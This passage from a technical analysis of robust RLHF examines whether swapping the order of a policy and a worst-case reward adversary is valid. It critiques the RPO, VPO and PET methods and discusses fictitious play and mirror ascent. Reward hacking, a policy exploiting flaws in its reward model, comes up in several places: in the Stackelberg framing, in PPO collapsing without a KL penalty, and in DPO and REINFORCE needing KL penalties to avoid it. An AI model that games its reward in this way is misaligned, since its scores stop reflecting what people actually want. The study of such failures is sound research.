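If R contains r*, then V*(r̂) ≤ V*(r*), because r̂ minimises V* over R. The reward-first value is therefore a lower bound on what the best policy could achieve under the true reward. But that best policy is π_r*, and finding it requires knowing r*. The trained policy, π_r̂, is only guaranteed to achieve V*(r̂) under r̂. Without a saddle point, this guarantees nothing about its value under r*.

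A small change to the heads-and-tails game guarantees the failure. Suppose the true reward scores heads at 1.1 and tails at −1.1, R also contains a false reward that scores heads at −1 and tails at 1, the baseline is an even split, and there is no KL penalty. An adversary moving first picks the false reward, because the policy can earn at most 1 under it, compared with 1.1 under the true reward. The policy then always answers "tails" and earns −1.1 under the true reward, which is worse than the baseline. The reward-first value of 1 is still a correct lower bound on the 1.1 that the best policy could earn. If the policy moves first, it splits evenly and earns 0.

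Minimising V* selects a reward under which no policy can gain much. Such a reward can still move the policy in the wrong direction, and when R has no saddle point, the best response to it has no guarantee of performing well under the other rewards in R.

A developer who has trained π_r̂ can still find a lower bound on its true value by searching R for the reward under which that policy does worst. The reward-first shortcut was meant to avoid this hard search, but the developer now has to do it for only one policy.

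### How the KL penalty connects the two policies

With a KL penalty, a small duality gap does limit how far apart the two policies can be. Written with V*, the identity behind the closed-form best response is

V(π, r) = V*(r) − β KL(π, π_r),

with the divergence averaged over prompts. A policy loses value under r in proportion to its divergence from the best response to r. Now take π = π̂ and r = r̂.

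1. The identity gives β KL(π̂, π_r̂) = V*(r̂) − V(π̂, r̂).
2. V*(r̂) is the reward-first value.
3. V(π̂, r̂) is at least min_{r∈R} V(π̂, r), which is the policy-first value.

Therefore

β KL(π̂, π_r̂) ≤ duality gap.

This result does not require convexity either. If the gap is zero, the two policies are identical. The inequality also holds in the penalised game, because λL(r) adds the same amount to V(π, r) and V*(r).

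Pinsker's inequality turns the divergence into a statement about reward. It says that the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, is at most √(KL/2). The expected true reward of two policies can differ by at most this distance times the range of r*, meaning its highest score minus its lowest. So

(true reward of π̂) − (true reward of π_r̂) ≤ (range of r*) × √(gap/(2β)).

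A gap can be ignored only if it is small compared with β. Liu and colleagues' guarantee uses β = 1/√N, so the gap has to shrink faster than 1/√N for the bound to go to zero. They multiply the value by a factor of order 1/√N, so in their units the gap has to shrink faster than 1/N. With ten thousand comparisons and a reward range of 1, the bound keeps the loss below 0.1 only if the gap is at most 0.0002.

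The five-response game shows how the bound performs. The reference policy is uniform, and the adversary who moves first is indifferent between the true reward and its mirror. Suppose it chooses the mirror. At β = 1, the policies are as follows.

| Policy | o | e₁ | e₂ | p | m | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| Policy-first | 0.084 | 0.229 | 0.229 | 0.229 | 0.229 | 0.916 |
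| Reward-first (mirror) | 0.067 | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.067 | 0.498 | 0.502 |

The policy-first policy avoids o and treats the other four responses alike. The reward-first policy puts half its probability on m, which is worthless, and does worse than the reference policy did before training. Using it leads to a loss of 0.414. The gap is 0.222 and the range of the true reward is 2, so the bound allows a loss of 2 × √(0.222/2) = 0.666.

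Searching R for the worst reward for the reward-first policy would reveal the problem, because that policy's lowest penalised value is 0.225, compared with 0.865 for the policy-first policy. If the adversary had settled on the true reward instead, the reward-first policy would have earned 1.363, so a positive gap makes a loss possible but not certain.

Changing β changes the picture considerably.

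| β | Gap | Largest loss the bound allows | Reward-first (mirror), true reward | Policy-first, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.861 | 4.15 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.222 | 0.666 | 0.502 | 0.916 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.064 | 0.775 | 0.816 |

The bound is uninformative at β = 0.1, because no loss can exceed the range of 2. It becomes informative at β = 10, but neither policy moves far from the reference at that value.

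One might hope that the dependence on gap/β comes from a loose proof and that a tiny gap is harmless after all. It isn't. Take two responses that nobody has compared, heads and tails, with an even split as both the reference policy and the baseline. Let R contain the true reward, with scores of 1/2 for heads and −1/2 for tails, and a false reward, with scores of −β for heads and β for tails. For any β below 1/2:

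- An adversary who moves first chooses the false reward, because it offers the policy very little. Its V* is β log cosh(1), or about 0.43β.
- The policy-first policy splits evenly. Any move toward heads loses value under the false reward, and any move toward tails loses value under the true one. The policy-first value is 0, and so is this policy's true reward.
- The reward-first policy answers "tails" with probability e/(e + e⁻¹), about 0.88, whatever β is. Its true reward is −0.38.

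At β = 0.01 the gap is 0.0043, less than half a percent of the reward range, and the loss is 0.38, within the bound of 0.47. The false reward gives the two responses nearly the same score, but when the penalty is weak, even a small difference in reward can shift the policy substantially. Adding comparisons elsewhere in the data and lowering β to match would shrink the gap without changing the loss.

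### Leaders and followers in other work

In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits first, and the other (the follower) responds after seeing the leader's move. Several papers describe RLHF as a Stackelberg game, but they disagree about who leads, and most of them do not describe the worst-case game.

In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) make the policy the leader. They study pipelines in which developers repeatedly retrain the reward model on new comparisons of the policy's own responses, so the policy's behaviour determines the data that the reward model fits next. They note that earlier work by Chakraborty and colleagues uses the reverse order.

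*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a survey of the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, describes the designer as the leader, who commits to a reward model and a KL penalty. The policy optimiser follows by maximising the penalised reward. Reward hacking is then the follower's best response to a badly chosen commitment.

Both descriptions are reasonable, since they concern different stages of the process. But neither game is zero-sum, because one player's gain is not the other's loss. The reward model in Gauthier and colleagues minimises its prediction error, and would give the policy a high score if the data supported one. With a fixed set of comparisons, its best fit would not depend on the policy, so the two would not be playing a game. The designer in Garrido-Merchán wants the resulting policy to behave well. In the five-response game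 without a KL penalty, the worst-case adversary is indifferent between the true reward and its mirror. Such a designer would choose the true reward if the designer could tell them apart, because the best response to the true reward earns 2 and the best response to the mirror earns 0.

The difference affects the gradient that a policy should follow. Gauthier and colleagues split the leader's gradient into the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed, and a "parameter-steering" term, which accounts for how the policy's responses change the retrained reward model. They argue that standard training is flawed because it omits the second term. The steering term has two factors, which are multiplied together. The first is how the policy's objective changes with the reward model's weights, and the second is how those weights change with the policy. In the penalised worst-case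 game, the adversary minimises the policy's own objective, so at an unconstrained minimum the first factor is zero and the steering term vanishes. Their remedy therefore makes no difference in that game, and their experiments are not evidence about it. They also assume that the reward model's loss is strongly convex in its weights, which they acknowledge does not hold globally for large neural networks.

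Moving first can be an advantage when the game is not zero-sum. In Garrido-Merchán's example, the leader would earn 2 if both players moved at once, but earns 3.5 by committing to an even mixture of its two actions, because the follower then switches to an action that suits the leader. In the worst-case game, which is zero-sum, a player can never do better by moving first than by moving second.

In a zero-sum game where both players can randomise over their moves, the leader's value equals the max-min value and the order of moves doesn't matter. Garrido-Merchán says this of zero-sum games in general, but it fails for a policy facing a set of neural reward models, because an adversary that leads has to commit to a single network.

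## Which published methods rely on swapping the order?

RPO, VPO and PET are all meant to train a policy against a worst-case reward, but they solve the reward-first problem instead because it is easier. When the reward is chosen first, the policy's best response has a formula, so a game between two networks becomes an ordinary minimisation over one. The three methods differ in how they justify the swap and in how well that justification applies to neural networks.

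### RPO: a worst-case reward becomes an imitation loss

Liu and colleagues call their method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). It starts from the penalised policy-first problem

max_π min_{r∈F} [ η V(π, r) + L(r) ],

where V includes the KL penalty and η sets the weight of the value against the data loss. Four steps lead from here to a training loss.

1. Swap the operators. The inner maximum is then ηV*(r) + L(r), and only a minimisation over r remains.
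2. Invert the formula for the best response, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z_r(x). Substituting this into V* cancels Z_r and leaves −β times the average of log(π_r/π_ref) over the baseline's responses.
3. Substitute the same expression into L. Only differences between scores matter there, so Z_r cancels again and L becomes the DPO loss.
4. Replace π_r with a language model π_θ and drop the terms that do not depend on θ:

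RPO loss = DPO loss − ηβ × (average of log π_θ(y|x) over the baseline's responses).

The added term is an imitation loss, the one developers use to fine-tune a model to reproduce example responses. When the baseline is the preferred responses in the dataset, the term adds almost no computation, because DPO already needs their probabilities. The DPO gradient only widens the margin between preferred and rejected responses, so the probabilities of both can fall, and they often do during training. The imitation term counteracts this by pushing up the probability of the preferred response.

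Everything after step 1 depends on the swap. Liu and colleagues justify it by assuming that F is compact and the payoff is convex-like in r, so that Fan's theorem applies. RPO returns the best response to the selected reward r̂. By their equivalence theorem, this is the pessimistic policy π̂, because the KL penalty rules out ties. The 1/√N guarantee for the policy-first problem therefore also applies to the RPO policy.

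They name linear rewards and Lipschitz functions as classes that satisfy the assumption. The list does not include reward networks of a fixed size, which almost never form a convex class.

Step 4 also changes which class has to be convex-like. RPO has no separate reward network, so its rewards are the functions β log(π_θ/π_ref) implicit in the language model. Averaging two of these with weights t and 1 − t gives the reward whose best response is proportional to π₁^t π₂^(1−t). A single language model of the same architecture and size is very unlikely to be able to reproduce that policy for every pair π₁ and π₂. It generates one token at a time, so each token's probability would have to include a factor for how much the two original models' distributions over possible continuations overlap. Multiplying their next-token probabilities and rescaling leaves that factor out.

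A table with a free probability for every response would make the policy class convex, and bounds on the log-ratios would make it compact. But minimising the RPO loss over unrestricted tables gives a policy that only produces responses from the dataset. If a table gives some probability to a response outside the dataset, removing that response and rescaling the rest leaves the ratios in the DPO loss unchanged and lowers the imitation loss. A real language model trained with RPO does produce new responses, because its weights tie the probabilities of different responses together, but these ties also make the policy class non-convex.

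RPO can fail in the five-response game. Suppose the implicit rewards are |w·x|, the reference policy is uniform, β is 1 and there are many comparisons. The true reward and its mirror then give the same RPO loss, whether the baseline is o or the preferred responses. If training settles on the mirror, it returns the policy that earns 0.502, while the policy-first solution earns 0.916.

Liu and colleagues tested RPO by repeating the training of two public chat models with about 7 billion parameters, Zephyr-7b-beta and Zephyr-7b-gemma, whose developers had used DPO. They chose η = 0.005 using held-out data and kept the other settings the same for RPO and DPO. (An appendix table lists "eta" as 0.01 and 0.05, but the table covers the remaining settings, so "eta" there probably means β.) GPT-4 judged the responses.

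| Measure | RPO (beta) | DPO (beta) | RPO (gemma) | DPO (gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the starting model | 79.0% | 77.3% | 71.7% | 67.3% |
| MT-Bench score, 1 to 10 | 7.381 | 7.278 | 7.916 | 7.688 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 23.28% | 21.15% | 15.51% | 15.36% |

In direct comparison, RPO beat DPO 56.0% of the time in the beta series and 54.0% in the gemma series. Each figure comes from 150 prompts, so the margin of error is about eight points and neither result alone rules out a tie. All the differences favour RPO, but most are small. The clearest one is in the training curves, where the preferred responses keep a notably higher probability under RPO than under DPO. An imitation loss should have this effect whether or not the swap is valid.

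### VPO: a slope that has to stay inside the class

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, arrive at essentially the same loss from the opposite direction. Their method, VPO, is reward-first from the start. It selects the reward

r̂ = the minimiser of [ L(r) + αV*(r) ] over r in F

and then takes the best response π̂. The term αV*(r) discourages rewards under which some policy could do very well. In place of subtracting a baseline, they require every reward to average zero under a fixed "calibration" policy, which removes the same ambiguity.

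The swap appears in the explanation of why this counts as pessimism. A lemma states that r̂ and π̂ form a saddle point. If so, π̂ also solves the policy-first problem. With f(π, r) = L(r) + αV(π, r), the proof is as follows.

1. By Danskin's theorem, the slope of max_π f(π, r) at r̂ equals the slope of f(π̂, r) at r̂ with the policy held fixed.
2. Since r̂ minimises max_π f(π, r), the slope from r̂ toward any other reward r′ in the class cannot be negative.
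3. For a fixed policy f is convex in r, so f(π̂, r′) is at least f(π̂, r̂) plus that slope, and hence at least f(π̂, r̂).

So no reward in the class does better than r̂ against π̂. The argument is correct if the class is convex. Step 2 needs convexity because a minimum over the class constrains the slope toward r′ only if the class contains the rewards close to r̂ in that direction. The set that Cen and colleagues define, all functions with zero average under the calibration policy, is convex. So is the set of linear rewards on fixed features, which they assume for their statistical guarantee. They prove that guarantee, also of order 1/√N, by using the saddle point again to bound how much r̂ overestimates the value of π̂.

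With a fixed-size network, the straight line from r̂ to r′ generally leaves the class immediately, so step 2 fails. If the proof uses the network's weights instead, step 2 holds for weights in the interior of their range, where every direction is available, but step 3 fails because f is not convex in the weights.

To quantify the failure in the five-response game, let β be 1 and suppose there is enough data that r̂ is practically the mirror reward. The best response to r̂ chooses p with probability 0.067 and m with probability 0.498. Moving from the mirror toward the true reward raises the score of p by 2 and lowers that of m by 2, while the data loss stays the same. The slope of V* in that direction is therefore 2(0.067 − 0.498), or about −0.86. The mirror is still a minimiser over the two rewards because the class contains no reward on the line between them.

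Cen and colleagues then rewrite VPO as a loss on the policy and drop the constraint on r, because every policy is the best response to some reward in their set. This reasoning holds when the loss is minimized over all possible policies. If the policies are limited to those one language model can represent, the rewards are limited to that model's implicit rewards, and the same difficulty arises as for RPO.

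Some of the VPO experiments meet the assumption behind the swap. In one synthetic problem, with ten responses, the implicit reward was a table. In another, with fifty, it was a linear function of fixed features. Over 50 runs, offline VPO came closer to the best achievable reward than a maximum-likelihood baseline did. This is evidence that pessimism helps when the swap is valid.

The offline test with language models used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Cen and colleagues paired the right answer to each training question with each of the three wrong ones, and trained two Llama 2 chat models and Flan-T5-XL on these comparisons. VPO was more accurate than DPO on all three models. DPO's accuracy dropped markedly after about 1,000 steps, while VPO's held steady. However, any duality gap on these data is probably small. A policy that answers every training question correctly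 is a best response to every reward that ranks the right answers first. For such rewards, the max-min and min-max values are therefore equal even without convexity, at least on the training questions and without a KL penalty.

VPO also has an online version, which collects new comparisons as it trains and encourages optimism by subtracting αV*(r), the term that the offline version adds. Both players then maximise, and two maximisations can always be swapped. The online results, which include gains on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench, therefore don't show whether a max and a min can be swapped.

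### PET: a guarantee without a convexity assumption

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, want to do without the KL penalty. They argue that it rules out good policies merely because they differ from the reference policy. Training a policy and a reward against each other is unstable, in their account, because the policy has to chase a moving reward. Their method, PET (pessimistic reward fine-tuning), gets around this with best-of-n sampling from a fixed base policy. Using r itself to pick the response gives the highest value under r that any best-of-n policy can reach. So the inner maximum again has a simple solution, and the reward-first problem becomes

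min_{r∈F} [ V(best-of-n with r, r) + λL(r) ].

PET starts from an ordinary trained reward model. At each step it draws n responses to each prompt in a batch, keeps the one with the highest score, and adjusts the reward model to lower that score relative to the score of a reference response while keeping its loss on the data small. The developer then optimises a policy against the finished reward model, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

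The accompanying theorem covers the best-of-n policy π̂ that uses the selected reward r̂. If F contains r* and its scores are bounded, the true reward of π̂ falls short of that of any best-of-n policy the data cover by at most a constant times (C² + 1)/√N. The bound has no KL term, and the theorem does not assume convexity.

The proof splits the shortfall of π̂ against a competitor π into three parts:

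[V(π, r*) − V(π, r̂)] + [V(π, r̂) − V(π̂, r̂)] + [V(π̂, r̂) − V(π̂, r*)].

Coverage controls the first bracket, once the difference in data loss is added to it. The second is at most zero because π̂ is the best response to r̂. For the third, the proof uses the inequality

V(π̂, r̂) + λL(r̂) ≤ V(π̂, r*) + λL(r*),

which holds if r̂ is the worst reward against π̂. But r̂ solves a different problem. It minimises V*(r) + λL(r), where the policy responds afresh to each reward. From this it follows only that V(π̂, r̂) + λL(r̂) ≤ V*(r*) + λL(r*), and V*(r*) can be much larger than V(π̂, r*). The inequality in the proof is half of the definition of a saddle point, and nothing in the theorem's assumptions supplies one.

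The five-response game provides a counterexample. Suppose the base policy is uniform, n is 64, the baseline is o, and e₁ and e₂ are compared against o equally often. The chance that 64 draws miss a particular response is less than one in a million.

| Reward used to pick | Response returned | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, w = (1, 1) | p | 2.0 |
| Mirror reward, w = (1, −1) | m | 0.0 |
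| Zero reward, w = (0, 0) | any of the five, at random | 0.8 |

The last row is the base policy. It counts as a best-of-n policy because the class contains the zero network and the sampler breaks ties at random. The data also cover it, with a coverage coefficient of 0.8, because the mirror gives the base policy its correct value of 0.8, and a reward that understates e₁ and e₂ by s each, with weights of the same sign pattern as either reward, understates the base policy by 0.8s. This coefficient uses the definition with a square root in the denominator, as do Zhan and colleagues and the bound that the proof borrows from Liu and colleagues. The definition printed in the paper omits the root, which would make the coefficient infinite here and the theorem vacuous.

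Flipping the sign of one weight changes neither the data loss nor the value that best-of-64 can reach, so the mirrored reward ties with the true reward for the minimum. If PET selects the mirrored reward, the policy earns about 0, 0.8 less than the base policy, regardless of the number of comparisons. But the theorem's bound shrinks toward zero as the number of comparisons grows. With scores limited to 2 and a million comparisons, it allows a shortfall of about 0.45 with 95% confidence.

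The counterexample also works without the tie. If the features of m are changed to (0.99, −0.99) and the base policy draws m 21% of the time and p 19%, the best score under the mirror is 1.98 instead of 2, so PET has to select the mirror once the data are plentiful. The base policy is still covered and earns 0.78, while the PET policy still earns about 0, so the theorem is false as stated.

Xu and colleagues also argue that PET finds approximately the most pessimistic reward among those that fit the data equally well. But in this example, the mirror is the most optimistic of these rewards about its own policy. It gives m a score of 2, while the true reward, which has the same data loss, gives m a score of 0.

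If the reward class were convex, the theorem would hold, except possibly when responses tie. The set of all rules for choosing one of n drawn responses, including random rules, is convex, so Sion's theorem provides a saddle point. Picking the highest score is the best rule against any given reward, so if r̂ gives no two responses the same score, its best-of-n policy is the policy in that saddle point. If there are ties, the sampler may have to break them in a particular way. In the five-response game, for example, the average of the two rewards gives four responses a score of 1. Picking among them at random earns a true reward of 1, but always picking m would earn 0.

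The experiments are much more encouraging than the theorem. Xu and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and had a larger language model compare the summaries with human-written ones. With best-of-64 sampling, the win rate rose from 32.0% with the ordinary reward model to 39.2% after PET. The gain was 9.8 points with best-of-16 and 2.6 points with best-of-128. They also trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

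| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| After PET | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| After PET | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, PPO on the ordinary reward model collapsed, and PET prevented this. The PET policy performed well despite being very far from the reference policy, which supports the claim that distance alone is a poor sign of reward hacking. PET's advantage over ordinary PPO with a KL penalty was much smaller. Averaged over two random seeds, the win rate was 41.4% for PET and 40.5% for PPO with the penalty, although the judge preferred the PET policy in 57.2% of direct comparisons. The theorem covers only best-of-n policies, so it does not apply to the PPO policies.

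### Why the results do not test the swap

None of these experiments measures the duality gap or compares the trained policy with one from a policy-first method on the same data. They usually compare against DPO or an ordinary reward model, neither of which is pessimistic in this sense, and a method can beat both without a saddle point. Lowering the scores of responses that the reward model overrates helps wherever one reward is the worst against every policy, as with response c in the three-response example. In those cases the order of moves makes no difference.

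RPO does not always improve on DPO. Xu and colleagues used RPO as a baseline, and its win rate on TL;DR was 34.0%, against 38.8% for DPO. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, RPO scored 93.5 and DPO 95.0. A competitor ran these tests on tasks that RPO's designers did not choose, but the runs used the original code, and a second seed gave similar figures. The results do not show that the swap failed, because the imitation loss might suit some datasets better than others.

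A direct test would freeze the trained policy π̂ and search for the reward that is worst against it. For a trained pair (π̂, r̂), compute

(highest value of any policy against r̂) − (lowest value of any reward against π̂).

With the penalised payoff, both terms include the data loss. Their difference is never less than the duality gap, and it is zero exactly when the pair is a saddle point. Liu and colleagues use this difference to prove their equivalence theorem, where the convex-like assumption makes it zero for the pessimistic policy paired with r̂. They do not estimate it for their trained models. In the five-response game at β = 1, the difference for the mirror and its best response is 1.087 − 0.225 = 0.862.

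PET already includes most of what this test needs. A developer could freeze the policy, keep training the reward model, and check whether the policy's value falls while the data loss stays low. A large fall would prove that the pair is not a saddle point. No fall would be weaker evidence that it is one, because the search might have missed a worse reward. For RPO and VPO, the developer would need a separate adversary, such as a second language model whose implicit reward fits the comparisons and gives the first model a low value.

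### Methods that keep the policy first

The swap is convenient, but a policy-first problem can be solved without it. One way is to let the adversary respond to the policy in every round:

1. Find the reward r_t in R that gives the current policy π_t its lowest value.
2. Multiply each response's probability by e^(s r_t(x, y)), where s is a small step size, and rescale to get π_{t+1}.
3. After T rounds, deploy the mixture π̄ that picks one of π₁, …, π_T at random for each prompt.

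Step 2 is the exponential-weights rule from online learning. Without a KL penalty, and with a suitable step size, its average value over the T rounds falls short of the best fixed policy's average by at most B√(log k/(2T)), where k is the number of possible responses, B is the range of the scores and the starting policy is uniform. This holds for any sequence of rewards, including one that an adversary chooses. It follows that

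min_{r∈R} V(π̄, r) ≥ average of V(π_t, r_t) ≥ max_π [average of V(π, r_t)] − error ≥ policy-first value − error.

The first inequality holds because each π_t gets at least as much under the mixture's worst reward as under its own worst reward. The last holds because every r_t gives a policy at least its worst-case value. The adversary never needs a weighted average of rewards, so R can be a set of networks or even two isolated functions. In the five-response game, the error is at most 0.18 after 100 rounds and 0.018 after 10,000.

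The main difficulty is in step 1, which needs a new search for the worst network in every round. If each search misses the minimum by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by ε. The developer must also keep the policies from all the rounds, or enough information to rebuild them. For a language model, step 2 is also a training run that reproduces the formula only approximately. RPO avoids all of this by training one model with one loss, which is why the swap is appealing.

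Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, train the adversary as a separate player. They build on methods that replace the reward with a preference function p(y₁, y₂), the probability that people prefer one response to another. In those methods, two policies compete to produce the response that p favours. The order of moves doesn't matter there, because both players are policies and can randomize over responses. Since the game is also symmetric, both can play the same policy, so developers need to train only one model.

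That shortcut stops working once p is uncertain and an adversary may choose it, because the game is no longer symmetric. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm, P3O, therefore alternates gradient steps between a policy and a preference model that trains against the policy's current responses. PRPO is a simpler version for Bradley-Terry rewards. The theoretical target is a policy that people would prefer to any competitor restricted to responses like those in the data, although P3O optimises an approximation to it. On summarisation and assistant tasks, with a Gemini model as the judge, both versions kept their quality as training continued. DPO and REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, needed strong KL penalties to avoid reward hacking and levelled off at a lower quality. The comparison supports pessimism in general, but it does not include RPO, VPO or PET, so it cannot show whether keeping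 the policy first helped.

Other methods use an adversary simple enough to solve by formula. With the independent intervals of Ahmed and colleagues, one reward is the worst against every policy, so the order of moves does not matter. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* similarly uses learned features that stay fixed while the policy trains. If a reward is linear in such features and its weights lie in an ellipsoid around an estimate, the lowest possible score of a response is its estimated score minus a multiple of the length of its feature vector, measured on a scale that the ellipsoid sets. The method's penalty has a similar form. It grows with a response's distance from the responses that the model gave before reinforcement learning, measured in units of the typical spread in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). The paper presents this penalty as equivalent to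 a pessimistic objective in the feature space. The order of moves would not matter there anyway, because a linear class with an ellipsoid of weights is convex, but the adversary can no longer change the features.

P3O and PRPO place no such limit on the adversary. But alternating gradient steps do not by themselves make the policy the first mover, because each player is updated before the other reaches its best response.

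## What does gradient training find when no saddle point exists?

The outcome depends on how widely the adversary can search. In the five-response game without a KL penalty, an adversary that can find the worst reward anywhere in R keeps the policy from ever settling, but the value of the average policy approaches the policy-first value of 1. An adversary that follows gradients in the network's weights can get stuck near its starting point. Training then settles on a policy that appears to be worth nearly 2 but may earn 0.

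### Best responses that go in circles

Suppose there is enough data that R contains only the true reward and its mirror, and that the players take turns making the best response to each other's latest move.

1. Under the true reward, the policy answers p and scores 2.
2. The adversary switches to the mirror, under which p scores 0.
3. The policy switches to m, which scores 2 under the mirror.
4. The adversary switches back to the true reward, under which m scores 0, and the policy returns to p.

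A developer who stops after step 1 deploys a policy that earns a true reward of 2, while one who stops after step 3 deploys a policy that earns 0, even though the training scores look the same. Over a full cycle, the policy answers p and m half the time each, and that mixture earns 1 under either reward.

In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each player responds in every round with a best response to the average of the opponent's past moves. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) restates Julia Robinson's theorem that in any finite zero-sum game, however the players break ties, these averages converge to the set of equilibria in which both players may mix. The adversary plays a single reward in each round, so the theorem applies even when R is not convex.

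In the five-response game, if ties go to p and to the true reward, the policy answers p for 3 rounds, m for 7, p for 11, m for 15, and so on. After k of these runs, or 2k² + k rounds, the worst-case value of the average policy is about 1/k below 1. This gap is therefore at most about √(2/T) after T rounds, which is 0.014 for 10,000 rounds.

Fictitious play can converge much more slowly in larger games. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that its error always shrinks like 1/√T. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, cite a proof of this for payoff tables that are positive on the diagonal and zero elsewhere, provided each player breaks ties by a fixed order. The part of our game that involves p and m is such a table. But Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, refuted the general conjecture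 with a game of ten moves per player in which the error shrinks only like T^(−1/3). Abernethy and colleagues then constructed, for every whole number k ≥ 2, a game with (k + 1)² − 5 moves per player in which the error shrinks like T^(−1/k). At k = 4, each player has 20 moves, and cutting the error to a tenth takes ten thousand times as many rounds.

The average policy may also keep drifting after its value has settled, so a changing policy doesn't prove that training has failed. Moon gives a game that we can read as having two responses, heads and tails, and three rewards that score them (1, 0), (0, 1) and (¼, ¼). Any policy that answers "heads" between 25% and 75% of the time has a worst-case value of ¼. Moon's theorem implies that the average policy in this game never converges to any one of these policies, although its worst-case value converges to ¼.

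### Small steps against an exact adversary

Mirror ascent, the exponential-weights update described earlier, moves in small steps and converges at a more dependable rate. Its average policy comes within B√(log k/(2T)) of the policy-first value, where k is now the number of possible responses and B is the range of the scores.

Without a KL penalty, a policy's lowest value over R, written g(π), is the minimum of a collection of linear functions. It is therefore concave whatever the shape of R, and the worst reward for the current policy gives a valid uphill direction. In the five-response game,

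g(π) = π(e₁) + π(e₂) + 2 min{π(p), π(m)},

which has a ridge where p and m are equally likely. Best responses fail because they move in the right direction without limit and leap from one side of the ridge to the other. With small steps the policy stays close to it. Starting from equal probabilities, mirror ascent tilts slightly toward m, then back to an even split, while the probability of o dies away. For 100 rounds, the step size behind the bound is 0.18, and even the tilted policy then ends with a worst-case value of 0.91.

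*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) attributes the constraint to causal order. The adversary computes its function from the current policy, so the policy must be chosen before that function is known and cannot be chosen to maximise it. The policies can only be chosen to do well over all rounds together, compared with any fixed alternative.

*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) applies this scheme to control tasks in which people compare whole sequences of actions. In each round, its algorithm, APPO, finds the reward that minimises the policy's advantage over the data plus a penalty for departing from the fitted reward's comparisons. It then updates the policy by exponential weights, and finally returns the average policy. APPO performed comparably to existing methods on simulated control tasks.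 The algorithm as stated uses an exact minimiser in every round, which a developer can only approximate with neural networks.

The number of rounds is also a problem. The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of possible responses, k, so it stays finite for text, but for responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, log k ≈ 1,082. Reducing the error to a tenth of the score range then takes about 54,000 rounds, each with its own search for the worst network.

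The choice of what to average also matters. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) proves a 1/√T rate for a related min-max problem, but only for the policy obtained by averaging the weights from all rounds. Such a proof needs a loss that is convex in the weights. A neural policy's loss generally isn't, so one has to average the policies' probabilities instead.

A KL penalty weakens the cycle but doesn't remove it. At β = 1, the best response to either reward gives that reward's highest-scoring option a probability of 0.498, and the other reward is then the worst case. An equal mixture of the two best responses has a penalised worst-case value of 0.841, slightly below the policy-first value of 0.865. Fictitious play closes this gap because the policy responds to the average of the past rewards. That average approaches the midpoint between the true reward and its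 mirror, and the best response to the midpoint is the policy-first policy.

### An adversary that follows gradients

Now suppose the adversary is the network |w·x| itself, trained by gradient descent on w₁ and w₂ to minimise the penalised objective ηV(π, r) + L(r). Here L is the average loss over equal numbers of comparisons of e₁ with o and of e₂ with o.

To move gradually from the true reward, w = (1, 1), to the mirror, w = (1, −1), the adversary has to take w₂ through 0, where the network scores e₂ and o equally. The loss per comparison of e₂ with o is 0.582 at w₂ = ±1 but log 2, or 0.693, at w₂ = 0. The adversary therefore has to cross a barrier of 0.11 nats per comparison (a nat is the unit of log-likelihood with natural logarithms), whereas jumping directly to the mirror would leave the loss unchanged.

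Whether gradient descent can cross the barrier depends on η.

1. For w₂ between 0 and 1, the slope of the loss per comparison of e₂ with o is σ(w₂) − σ(1). Close to 0 this is ½ − σ(1), or −0.231.
2. Those comparisons are half of the data, so near 0 the loss pushes w₂ back up at a rate of ½(σ(1) − ½), about 0.116.
3. The value term can push w₂ down at a rate of at most η, because a unit change in w₂ changes no response's score by more than one point.

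If η is below 0.116, then, w₂ cannot cross zero under any policy, provided the gradient steps are small. The same holds for w₁.

While both weights are positive, p has the highest score, so the policy moves to p and stays there. The adversary lowers both weights to a common value t, where the two pushes balance and σ(t) = σ(1) − 2η. With η = 0.005, the setting in the RPO experiments, t is 0.95 and the policy appears to be worth 1.90. Training then stops moving either player, because the policy is a best response to the reward and no small change of weights helps the adversary.

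If the fitted reward starts with weights of opposite sign, the same process ends at m, again with an apparent value of 1.90, and the policy earns a true reward of 0. Both signs fit the comparisons equally well, so a random initialisation is equally likely to lead to either.

Training converges here because it solves a smaller game, in which the adversary can use only positive weights. In that region, the payoff is convex in w because |w₁ − w₂| is convex and the other scores are linear. By Sion's theorem, the restricted game therefore has a saddle point, and gradient training finds it. In the full game, the adversary can flip the sign of one weight, which lowers the apparent value from 1.90 to 0 without changing the data loss.

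The pair that training finds also solves the penalised reward-first problem. At η = 0.05, t is 0.54, the same value that an adversary moving first chose at λ = 20. A developer may write max-min in the code, with the reward in the inner loop, and still get the min-max solution because the inner search is local. Running the inner loop to convergence before every policy update doesn't change this, because the adversary still converges on the side of the barrier it is already on.

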